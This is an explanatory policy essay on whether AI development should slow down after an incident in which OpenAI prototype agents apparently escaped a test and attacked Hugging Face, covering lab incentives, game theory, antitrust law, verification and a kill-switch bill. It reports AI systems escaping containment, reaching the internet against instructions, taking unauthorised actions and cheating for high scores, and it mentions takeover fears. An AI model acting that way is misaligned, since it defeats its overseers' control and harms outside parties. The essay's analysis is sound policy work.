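Trump's objection depends on China, so a verified agreement that bound Chinese developers would remove most of it. The agreement would have to cover computing power at home and abroad, and probably the publication of model weights. Limits on publishing weights might be hard to negotiate, because Fortune (2026) observed in July that Xi was defending openness against restrictions in much the same language as the American companies behind the letter. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A clear rule for using the incident channel would be modest progress, and an exchange of information about large training runs would be a much better sign. Without an agreement, evidence that the American lead was closer to two years than to four months would make a short slowdown easier to accept.

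Someone who shares Zuckerberg's fear would need different assurances, above all that existing models would stay available and that no company or official could extend the limits alone. People who trust containment would be most persuaded by an escape from a lab that had followed all the recommended precautions. The case for slowing down would be weaker if labs tested much stronger models for a year or two without a serious escape and could explain how their models behaved.

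An agreement with China would not persuade an opponent who thinks faster progress is worth the danger even when every country is equally free to slow down. That person would change their mind only if they came to think the danger was greater.

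## How the remarks were received, and Altman's earlier record on speed

Much of the press treated Altman's remark as a change of position. NDTV reported that he had acknowledged "for the first time" that AI development may need to be paced so that society can adapt. Axios described him as "a leading proponent of AI acceleration" and said the break-in had rattled him. Reporters had reasons to be surprised, but NDTV's claim is false. OpenAI published the same argument in February 2023, and Altman put his name to versions of it in May 2023 and in June 2026, seven weeks before the interview.

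### The 2018 charter

Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalls. OpenAI made its first formal statement about speed in its 2018 charter, which covers the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of this work could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The promise would typically take effect when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

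The pledge in OpenAI's charter would take one competitor out of the race, but the remaining leader might go faster with OpenAI's help, so it was not a promise to slow AI down. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to stay at the cutting edge, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

The promise depends on OpenAI judging a rival to be "value-aligned", and OpenAI's leaders have not described Anthropic, their closest rival, that way. In April 2026, chief revenue officer Denise Dresser told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI, according to Platformer. OpenAI is unlikely to stand aside for a competitor it sees this way.

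### The 2023 posts and the pause letter

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post from February 2023, OpenAI wrote that it would probably be important for AGI developers to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". It said a slower transition from AGI to much stronger systems would be easier to make safe. It added that even if nobody needed extra time to solve alignment, slowing down might be important "to give society enough time to adapt", which is very nearly what Altman said in July 2026.

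OpenAI added that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how quickly they increased the computing power used for new models. For the time being, it would give society time by continuing to release models, because it thought people would adjust better to small steps than to one sudden jump. It said it would change that plan significantly if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

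The following month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing models more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among those who signed it. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

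Altman's response to the letter is the main evidence for the view that he later reversed himself. At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 2023, he said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". But he also said he agreed with parts of it, according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). Gizmodo quoted him as saying that "the safety bar has got to increase" as capabilities grow more serious, and that the letter was not the best way to do this. He was rejecting one proposal for a pause, and his complaint about "where" suggests he could have supported a more precise one.

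He also told the audience that OpenAI was not training GPT-4's successor. In May he told a Senate hearing that the company had no plans to start within the next six months, according to The Decoder (2023). A six-month pause would therefore have delayed its next flagship model very little, so he probably had another reason for objecting, perhaps the precedent a pause would set.

Less than six weeks after the MIT event, Altman proposed a potentially much stricter measure. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that the leading developers could agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit the growth of frontier capabilities to a certain rate per year. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the authority to inspect the most powerful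 AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of such a regime.

A yearly limit can delay AI more than a pause because the delay grows each year. Suppose labs quadruple the computing power behind their largest models every year, then agree to only double it each year. The model they would have trained after one year comes after two, and the one due after three years comes after six. A six-month pause would have delayed either model by about six months. But Altman and his co-authors named no rate, so their limit could also have been too loose to slow anyone.

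They opposed a complete stop. They wrote that superintelligence was getting cheaper to build every year and attracting more developers, so preventing it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. A week later Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the statement contained hardly more nuance than the letter he had criticised. It also required much less of him, because it did not call for anyone to slow down.

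### Two years of mixed signals

Altman sounded more confident in 2025. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that it had so far been much less weird than one might expect. In July 2025, the comedian Theo Von asked him whether AI development should slow down. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’* that Altman described a race among the leading companies and said that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would. The article paraphrases Altman here, and Fortune used generative AI for its first draft, so the exact wording is weak evidence of what he said.

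Even taken at face value, the answer only explains why OpenAI would not slow down alone, and Altman could still have wanted everyone to slow down together. He also compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project that year. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July 2026 petition, used the same comparison to argue for restraint, warning that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

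OpenAI returned to the subject in November with *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which said that safety research could help the world decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as it approached recursive self-improvement. But the company wanted minimal new regulation for models about as capable as those of the day, and thought that society would keep finding ways to "co-evolve" with the technology. It expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant" despite rapid progress.

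By February 2026 Altman sounded less sure of that. In New Delhi he said the world was not prepared and that progress inside the leading labs was faster than he had expected, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). He called the pace "stressful and anxiety-inducing". In April, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote that public fear of AI was justified, but asked people to tone down their rhetoric.

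Later that month, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out how OpenAI meant to act. One principle allowed the company to change course, and Altman suggested that it might eventually have to weigh giving people more powerful AI against making society more resilient, according to The Decoder. His example, however, was a case where OpenAI's worries were overblown in hindsight. The company had worried about releasing the trained parameters of GPT-2, an early model, and the episode led to its policy of gradual release.

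The clearest precedent for the July remark dates from June 8, when Altman and Pachocki (2026) proposed an international organisation in *Built for broad benefit*. It would let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment" could keep pace. They used "resilience" to mean the precautions a society builds around a technology, such as seatbelts, driving licences and crash tests for cars, which is close to what Altman later called hardening.

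The same post committed OpenAI to building an automated AI researcher, the technology most likely to make a slowdown necessary. The plan was to accelerate research while hoping that someone else could slow it. That position is coherent if the international body exists in time, but the post did not commit OpenAI to delaying the automated researcher until it does.

When the proposal appeared, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* said calls for a slowdown were growing, and Semafor covered the proposal together with OpenAI's filing for a stock market listing. On July 1 Altman also called in the Financial Times for a US-led international forum. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, analyse risks and give the technology to countries and companies that followed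 the rules. SiliconANGLE did not list slowing development among the forum's functions.

### How far Altman's view had changed

Altman's position in July 2026 on whether and why AI development might have to slow down was the same one OpenAI had published more than three years earlier. His wording was weaker, since he said in the interview that "we may have to" pace development, while OpenAI had said in 2023 that coordinating to slow down would "likely be important".

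He was also less specific than before. He did not say how to meet his own conditions about collusion and regulatory capture. In May 2023 and June 2026 he had proposed an international organisation for this sort of coordination. He could have repeated that proposal, although it may not solve the problem, since the labs would still have great influence over such a body.

The problem seemed nearer in July 2026 than it had in 2023, when OpenAI was writing about future systems. Altman was now talking about abilities that models already had, days after his company had halted some of its own work. Someone who believes in slowing down at critical junctures will talk about it more when one seems close, without having changed their mind about the principle. Altman had changed his estimate of where AI stood, and he had announced part of that change in New Delhi before the Hugging Face attack.

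Altman's view of how society would prepare also shifted. OpenAI had long argued that people would adapt by using a steady series of new models. By June 2026 Altman thought releases might have to slow down for people to keep up. OpenAI had allowed for this in 2023, so the shift was at most one of emphasis. It came before the attack, which made him speak about it with more feeling and to a larger audience.

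### Why it looked like a break

Forkast wrote that "something shifted in Sam Altman this month" and contrasted the interview with his criticism of the 2023 letter. Сизов drew the same contrast and thought the attack had helped soften Altman's view. TechCrunch introduced an episode of its podcast Equity by saying Altman had spoken "after years of pushing full speed ahead on AI". All three leave the 2023 posts and the June proposal out of their comparisons, so they exaggerate the change in what he said.

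They are more convincing as judgements of OpenAI's past actions. Platformer's April column, by a writer engaged to an Anthropic employee, listed OpenAI's efforts against regulation. The company lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety standards for frontier labs, and tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It had a sheriff serve a subpoena on a nonprofit advocate of a later California transparency law, as part of an inquiry into whether Musk was influencing OpenAI's critics. It also backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally.

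A person can oppose particular laws and still support a slowdown, and Altman had said he preferred international coordination. But OpenAI had spent years resisting modest domestic rules while proposing a much stronger international authority that did not exist. Anyone who had followed the company's lobbying and frequent product releases had reason to be surprised when its chief executive suggested slowing down.

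Nolan was more cautious, describing a "vibe shift" in the industry but doubting that the labs were ready to slow down. Several AI safety experts had told Nolan that the attack might oblige OpenAI to pause anyway. In its Preparedness Framework, the company had promised to halt development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of danger until adequate safeguards existed. At the end of July it had neither confirmed nor denied that its models had reached that level. If they had, the halt Altman described fulfilled an old promise and is weak evidence of any new willingness to slow down.

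OpenAI presented its deactivation of the prototype as a precaution. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, which helped to organise the employees' petition, warned that this step could be falsely reassuring, because the habit of cheating to get a high score comes more from training methods than from any one model. OpenAI's August review later supported his point by tracing the behaviour to rewards in the prototype's training. The writer Andrew Curran raised a speculative concern that future models would learn to hide an escape from accounts of the deactivation in their training data.

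### Poor security as an argument for pacing

Other listeners accepted that the attack was serious but did not see why it should lead to a debate about the speed of the whole industry. Anthony Ha gave the fullest version of this reaction in *Sam Altman and AI’s decel debate*, a partial transcript of the Equity episode. He stressed that OpenAI had apparently failed to secure its test site, since the model should never have been able to get online. Sean O'Kane compared the attack to the Watergate burglary, because it was loud and messy and did not need to be sophisticated, and said both companies could probably have prevented it.

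Ha objected more broadly to the choice between accelerating and decelerating, which "kind of suggests that there's only one path" and leaves people to decide only how fast to follow it. Ha also wanted to ask about different guardrails and different paths. The criticism is fair, because Altman moved in a few sentences from OpenAI's sandbox to the pace of AI development, and a company with a security failure has an interest in presenting it as everyone's problem.

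The hosts spoke in the first days of August, before OpenAI published its full report. The attack turned out to be more advanced than O'Kane suggested with the comparison, and OpenAI's missed warnings were worse than the hosts knew. Neither finding settles Ha's question of whether a slowdown is the right remedy, and this attack was not Altman's only reason for concern about the rate of progress.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

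Sizov argued that large labs have a financial incentive to exaggerate the danger of their systems, which makes their safety concerns hard to separate from their business interests. Dean Ball of OpenAI had said that the Chinese model Kimi K3 threatened the economics of the frontier labs, so a rule against dangerous models might also protect those labs from a cheaper competitor.

On Capitol Hill, Altman said that pacing was "in everyone's interest". CBS News noted that slowing development runs counter to the business goals of competing companies. That is plainly right for a lab acting alone, so whether pacing was in OpenAI's interest depends on who else would slow down.

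An agreement among AI labs to slow down can look like collusion even when its purpose is safety, because it could be very profitable for them. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $500 million a month, after running costs, until a better one replaces it. If competition forces the lab to replace it every six months, the lab only breaks even. If all the labs agree to wait nine months, each makes $1.5 billion on every model, and its customers wait longer for a better one.

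The profit disappears if a company outside the agreement offers a better or cheaper model in the meantime, as Moonshot might have done with K3. The leading labs would therefore gain most from limits that also bound their challengers, and least from limits that applied only at the frontier and let challengers catch up. Altman proposed neither in July. His warning about regulatory capture and OpenAI's record of fighting safety laws also fit poorly with a plan to use regulation against rivals. However, a company can oppose rules that cost it money and still welcome rules that mostly hurt its competitors.

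A simpler suspicion fits the facts better, that talking about pacing helped OpenAI without committing it to anything. Altman was in Washington that week to show officials a new family of models. Sounding cautious could make officials more comfortable with the release, while describing AI as almost too powerful could make it more attractive to buyers. The remark also shifted some attention from OpenAI's mistakes to a problem the whole industry shared.

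But warnings can also hurt a company's business. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a report by The Information that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Dario Amodei to talk less about disaster. They evidently did not think such talk was good publicity. Officials who believe a model is dangerous can also restrict it, as they did to Anthropic in June.

The planned stock market listings do not settle the matter either. O'Kane thought Altman was smart to use an advantage over Anthropic. OpenAI was in no hurry to go public, so Altman could speak more freely about slowing down than Anthropic, which was already talking to bankers. Yet in June Anthropic had called for a way to pause, and Amodei signed the petition that Altman did not, so the approaching listing had not stopped them from speaking out. Kirsten Korosec, the third host, asked how OpenAI could raise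 money, increase its revenue and list successfully while pacing its development. Those goals give OpenAI a reason to abandon a slowdown, whatever its motive for suggesting one.

OpenAI was writing about slowing down in February 2023, long before K3 and the listing, which weakens any explanation of Altman's remarks based only on the events of July 2026. It also makes it unlikely that he invented the argument to distract people from the attack. This earlier record does not prove that he was sincere, because OpenAI was a leader in 2023 too, and leaders can profit from limits at any time.

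Altman could be right even if he stood to gain. The case for giving defenders time rests largely on repair records and on an attack that Hugging Face documented itself, and neither depends on his motives. His motives matter more when outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's word, as they do about the abilities of an unreleased model. They also matter for predicting whether OpenAI would keep to a slowdown that began to cost it money. O'Kane expected the labs to drop their caution when their incentives changed, and in February Anthropic had already softened an earlier commitment to pause.

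### Too little for the pause campaigners

Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Altman criticised in 2023. In August, after OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra, Aguirre told Axios that if people wanted to stay in charge of their civilisation, "it will take more than a unilateral temporary pause". Aguirre was not commenting on the July interview, but his criticism applies more strongly to it, because Altman had only raised the possibility of slowing down.

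Aguirre wanted governments to stop the creation of "superhuman, autonomous AI systems" immediately and steer development towards tools that people can control. His proposal went well beyond the six-month pause his institute had asked for in 2023. It also roughly answered Altman's old question about where a pause is needed, because it would exempt weaker or more controllable systems. The boundary would be hard to draw, since labs were already selling autonomous agents that outperformed most people at some tasks.

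Altman and Aguirre differ most on whether anyone could enforce a stop. Altman argued in 2023 that enforcement would require worldwide surveillance and might still fail, so he preferred to limit the rate of progress. But a yearly limit on capabilities would need inspections too, since a lab could exceed it in secret. Altman had also effectively made the same objection to a unilateral pause as Aguirre when he told Von that someone else would move if OpenAI did not.

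## Can companies slow down together without government orders?

If every lab believes a rival would keep going when it stopped, none will start a slowdown, even if all of them want one. Companies could slow down voluntarily, by individual choice or by agreement, with no legal duty to do so. A government could also mandate a slowdown and punish labs that ignored it. In July 2026, the people debating the pace of AI development wanted different mixtures of voluntary and mandated slowdowns.

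### Where the parties stood in July

Altman's position is the hardest to determine, since Forkast reported that he favoured self-regulation by the labs, while Semafor reported that he supported legislation to slow AI down. In an earlier interview, on July 9, he told CNBC that officials were testing new models for problems, and that this was "good as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). This suggests that he probably wanted both an industry arrangement and a role for government. But he published no terms for an agreement among labs and named no bill that would slow them.

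Amodei made a more specific proposal in a statement Anthropic published on July 27. He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether or not their developers publish the weights. Testers would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. He said testing would have to be global to work, so China's government would have to take part. He thought it might, because preventing AI-made biological weapons is in China's interest too.

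Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed mandatory outside audits for models above a threshold of computing power, according to Coin Insider. The audits would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei compared them to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, and wanted the system to include the power to block or reverse a model's release.

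The petitioners asked the government to support work on tools for slowing development, but did not say who should use them. The White House preferred voluntary tests, which were the subject of the August 1 framework that Trump ordered on June 2 in Executive Order 14409. Of these parties, only Altman, as paraphrased by Semafor, was asking for a law ordering labs to slow down.

Required testing can slow AI anyway, as its opponents point out. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and a handicap against China, Fortune (2026) reported. Whether he is right depends on whether labs submit models faster than the agency can test them. If the agency keeps up and each test takes two months, each model comes out two months late, but the interval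 between models stays the same. If labs submit six models a year and the agency can test only four, four models are waiting after two years, and a newly submitted model waits a year before its test begins. Even then, labs could keep training stronger models and using them internally.

Testing also has dangers. The August letter published by Rep. Casar's office cites incidents at two outside testers of OpenAI's models. At Britain's AI Security Institute, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions involving real external accounts. At the security company Irregular, models reached the internet after being told they had no access to it. A law that led to more of these tests would need rules for the testers as well as the labs.

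### Two labs and a reason to race

Axios compared the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose there are only two labs, and each must either slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented. Lab A's comes first in each cell, and higher is better.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
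| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If lab B slows down, lab A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better for each lab whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both slowed down. Promising to slow down doesn't change this, because each lab still gains 1 by breaking the promise.

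A penalty for breaking the deal can change the result. Let *p* be the chance that a lab which races gets caught, and *F* the penalty, in the same units as the payoffs. If the other lab slows, racing is worth 4 − *pF* on average and slowing is worth 3, so slowing is at least as good when *pF* is 1 or more. Inspectors must catch at least half of all cheating if the penalty is 2, but only one case in ten if it is 10, and no penalty is large enough if they have no chance of catching anyone.

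A law can punish a lab for racing even when its rival is also racing, so slowing remains the better choice at the same penalty threshold. But a private deal usually collapses once one side breaks it, and if neither lab then expects a penalty, both go back to racing.

Rivals can sometimes cooperate without an outside enforcer if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each lab slows as long as the other does, but races permanently once it sees the other racing. A lab that cheats would gain 1 point in the first round and lose 1 in every later round, compared with continuing to cooperate. If each round matters at least half as much to the lab as the one before, cheating leaves it no better off.

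That kind of cooperation depends on detecting cheating quickly. If each round matters 90% as much as the last, cooperation survives when cheating stays hidden for six rounds but fails at seven, because the cheater collects 4 per round for too long before punishment starts. Later rounds must also still matter. If the petitioners are right about AI systems building their successors, a few months of secret racing might give one lab a permanent lead, and no later punishment would deter it.

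### When trust could be enough

Racing alone may be worth less than the first table assumes, because a lab that hurries could lose control of its own model. If racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4 and the other payoffs stay the same, A does better by slowing when B slows, getting 3 instead of 2.5. The same is true for B, so neither lab needs the threat of a penalty to slow down if the other does.

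But if B races, A still does better by racing. A's best choice depends on the probability, *q*, that it assigns to B slowing. Slowing is worth 1 + 2*q* on average and racing is worth 2 + 0.5*q*, so slowing is better when *q* is above two-thirds. Two labs that trust each other enough can therefore slow down without government involvement. If each thinks the other has only a 60% chance of slowing, both will race, even though both would have kept a promise to slow.

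Some evidence suggests that lab leaders see the problem this way. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that agents with greater abilities but similar misalignment to those in the July attack could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the whole internet. A lab that expected its own models to do that would have little to gain by racing alone.

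Most of the evidence suggests that companies can't slow down together without government orders. No lab paused after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Nicholas Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, notes that a lab may give too little weight to the harm from a catastrophe because people outside the industry would bear most of it. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead adds that each lab may think itself more careful than its competitors and so believe that winning the race would make the world safer, which makes racing alone more attractive.

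Today's labs are therefore probably closer to the first table than the second, though that could change if their leaders came to expect an accident that would ruin the winner as well. Even then, a lab that preferred slowing down together might still race because it suspected that a rival did not, so labs would need some basis for trusting each other.

A competitor outside the deal makes it harder for the two labs to slow together in both cases. Suppose each lab that slows loses *x* to an outsider that keeps racing, while a lab that races loses nothing to it. The expected penalty in the first case must then be at least 1 + *x*, and trust is enough in the second only if *x* is no more than 0.5. If *x* is greater than 1, the two labs do worse by slowing together than by racing together, so they would not want the deal even if both were certain to keep it.

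The outsider might be a Chinese lab or an American one that refused to sign. If that lab is far behind or short of chips, *x* is small and the deal can last for a while. A government can reduce *x* at home by binding every lab under its jurisdiction, which a private agreement cannot do.

### Why an agreement could be illegal

Altman did not want pacing to feel like collusion, but under US law it might be collusion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, classically agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means they don't consider the reasons for them. As Felstead explains, labs that agree to stop developing and releasing models are, in form, limiting output.

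The law is strict because such agreements can be very profitable, whatever reason the companies give for them.

Felstead compares several versions of a pause, building on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Labs would test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, other labs would stop work on similar models, and all would resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves:

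- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If the labs sign a formal agreement with one another, a court could treat it as illegal per se.

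Monitoring and penalties discourage labs from cheating, but they also help a prosecutor prove that the labs made an agreement. A slowdown without them is the safest legally but does the least to stop a lab from racing.

Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. A pause that began only when a model failed a dangerous-capability test would be narrower than a ban on all competitive bids, and Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic. But a lab's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss, and that state attorneys general could sue even if federal authorities decided not to.

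#### Permission from the authorities

Labs can reduce their antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, though its answer does not bind states or private plaintiffs. Congress can also pass an exemption, which Felstead suggested in Lawfare in March could be modelled on the existing one for companies that share information about cyber threats. A federal law on joint research already gives some protection to companies that cooperate, but it is a poor fit for an agreement *not* to do research.

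The agencies can also publish guidance. On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on collaboration between competitors, according to the Mercatus Center's submission. Several other submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. The International Center for Law & Economics pointed to a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released to the public, perhaps because of antitrust concerns. Anthropic had said that clearer rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards".

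In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but warned companies about sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). State attorneys general opposed simple rules that would declare some kinds of information-sharing safe, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

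The labs' most direct request came in September, when Amodei publicly asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Governments would only need to permit these conversations, not join them. He did not apply for clearance of a particular agreement, and permission to talk would not by itself allow companies to agree on a limit. Amodei wrote separately that some useful forms of coordination on pacing were legally difficult and would need government support.

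A US waiver would not protect the labs in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Since then, the only comparable protection it has written for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability standards.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". That is too strong as a general verdict, because Felstead is not an AI company, yet raised the same legal problem in June and opposed any broad exemption. But Hanley and Rao's suspicion is a good reason to keep a waiver narrow. For example, the waiver could exclude talks about prices and release dates, and require officials to attend the talks it allows.

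Companies do not break the law merely by copying one another in public. On September 12 Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, and he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Three days later Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). Each company can make such promises separately, but if they began to promise specific slowdowns on condition that the others did the same, a prosecutor could argue that they had made an agreement.

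A law ordering labs to stop at certain danger levels would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. The law would also penalize labs that didn't stop, and a private deal has no such penalty. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, and the least likely in the near term.

### How a rival would know

A lab that agrees to slow down needs evidence that its competitors are slowing down too. Inspectors would have to find out how much computing power each company controls, including rented machines and data centres abroad, and what it uses them for. Measuring the computing power is easier than determining its use, because large data centres need buildings and a lot of electricity. But the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so a company could disguise training as answering questions. Researchers can also improve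 a model without a large training run by finding a more efficient method.

Telling these activities apart requires people inside the lab. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic's version would give them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by late November.

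Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. In the model above, evaluators raise the chance of catching a cheat but do not set the penalty. A lab caught racing might lose customers, staff or investors, but it might also gain some if it announced a much better model at the same time.

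The companies invite the evaluators and could send them away unless a law or contract prevented it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow down, so its leaders had strong financial reasons to be lenient with themselves. That is a reason to have someone else appoint the evaluators rather than to do without them.

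Inspections can deter breaches even if inspectors aren't certain to catch every one. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing a secret training run each month, they will catch a three-month run 27% of the time and a year-long run 72% of the time. For the labs in the first table, a penalty of 4 is just enough to make even the three-month run unattractive, but a penalty of 3 is too small.

Companies would still have to convince their rivals that they had slowed down. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was too uncertain to show a competitor whether a promised slowdown had happened, and Anthropic kept much of the evidence out of the public version. Competitors might trust an auditor with access to every lab to confirm a slowdown without revealing anyone's secrets, but no such auditor was policing a joint slowdown in 2026.

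Much less exists between countries. Amodei's third step is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and he concedes that checking compliance would be hard. Inspecting a Chinese lab would require China's consent, and probably American consent to similar inspections in return.

### What the US government had already restricted

In June, the US government held back two Anthropic models without a new law. Its export controls banned foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both. The government lifted the controls after weeks of talks, during which Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards, Smillie reported.

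The administration pressured OpenAI less formally, and the company at first gave GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. It released the model to the public on July 9, after what it described as a green light from the government. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the discussions but did not specify them. No statute required OpenAI to wait, so the delay was legally voluntary, but a company that needs the government's goodwill may not feel it has a choice.

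These two cases show that a lab can accept a delay even when not all its rivals do. But the delays affected only access to finished models, and neither stopped a lab from training the next one. The government also dealt with one company at a time, so each had reason to fear that a competitor would use the delay to get ahead. To slow the whole field this way, an administration would have to apply the same pressure to every lab and extend it to their internal work.

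### Inquiries into the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face prompted letters from both parties. On July 31 Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing on how its models had escaped and why it had apparently failed to notice in time. In their letter, they also pointed out that safety filters can stop defenders from using a model to investigate an attack (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

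After listening to Altman's podcast interview, 29 House Democrats sent him 23 questions on August 10 and called for hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails. They asked whether OpenAI had "paused training" on all its models or only on the prototype, and on what basis it had decided it was safe to resume. They also asked whether it would keep pursuing AI that could improve itself before adequate safeguards were in place. Full answers would help outsiders judge any later slowdown, but the letter is not binding, and a committee would have to issue a subpoena to compel them.

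The attorneys general of 15 states, all Republicans, went further on August 3. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told OpenAI to preserve its records and said it might have broken state and federal law. They also asked it to stop the kind of internal test that had led to the attack until it showed that it could run such tests responsibly.

That last request came closest to asking for a halt, but it concerned tests, not model development. It could backfire if OpenAI stopped testing but kept training, because the company would then know less about what it was building. The request would slow development only if OpenAI also held back untested models. It was not a court order, although the attorneys general said they intended to take decisive action.

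### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) came closer than any other bill to giving the government power to slow AI down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a "slow down or shutdown" of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm.

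The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives a narrower power than those words suggest. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and only if their operators sell access to them and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report any serious incident within 15 days.

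After such an incident, the secretary could order the company to use any of those abilities and send inspectors to check that it complied. Ignoring an order could cost the company $20 million a day. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

An incident counts if a model's unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It also counts if a model sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor or otherwise escapes control. The secretary can use the emergency power only after finding that such an incident has occurred, so the power does not cover dangers that experts merely expect.

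The definition also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and the July attack began in a structured test. The government could argue that the test had effectively ended once the agents were on other companies' servers. OpenAI could reply that the test was still running, and that its prototype fell outside the bill because the company had never sold access to it. The bill might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face attack, even though that attack made the bill more urgent.

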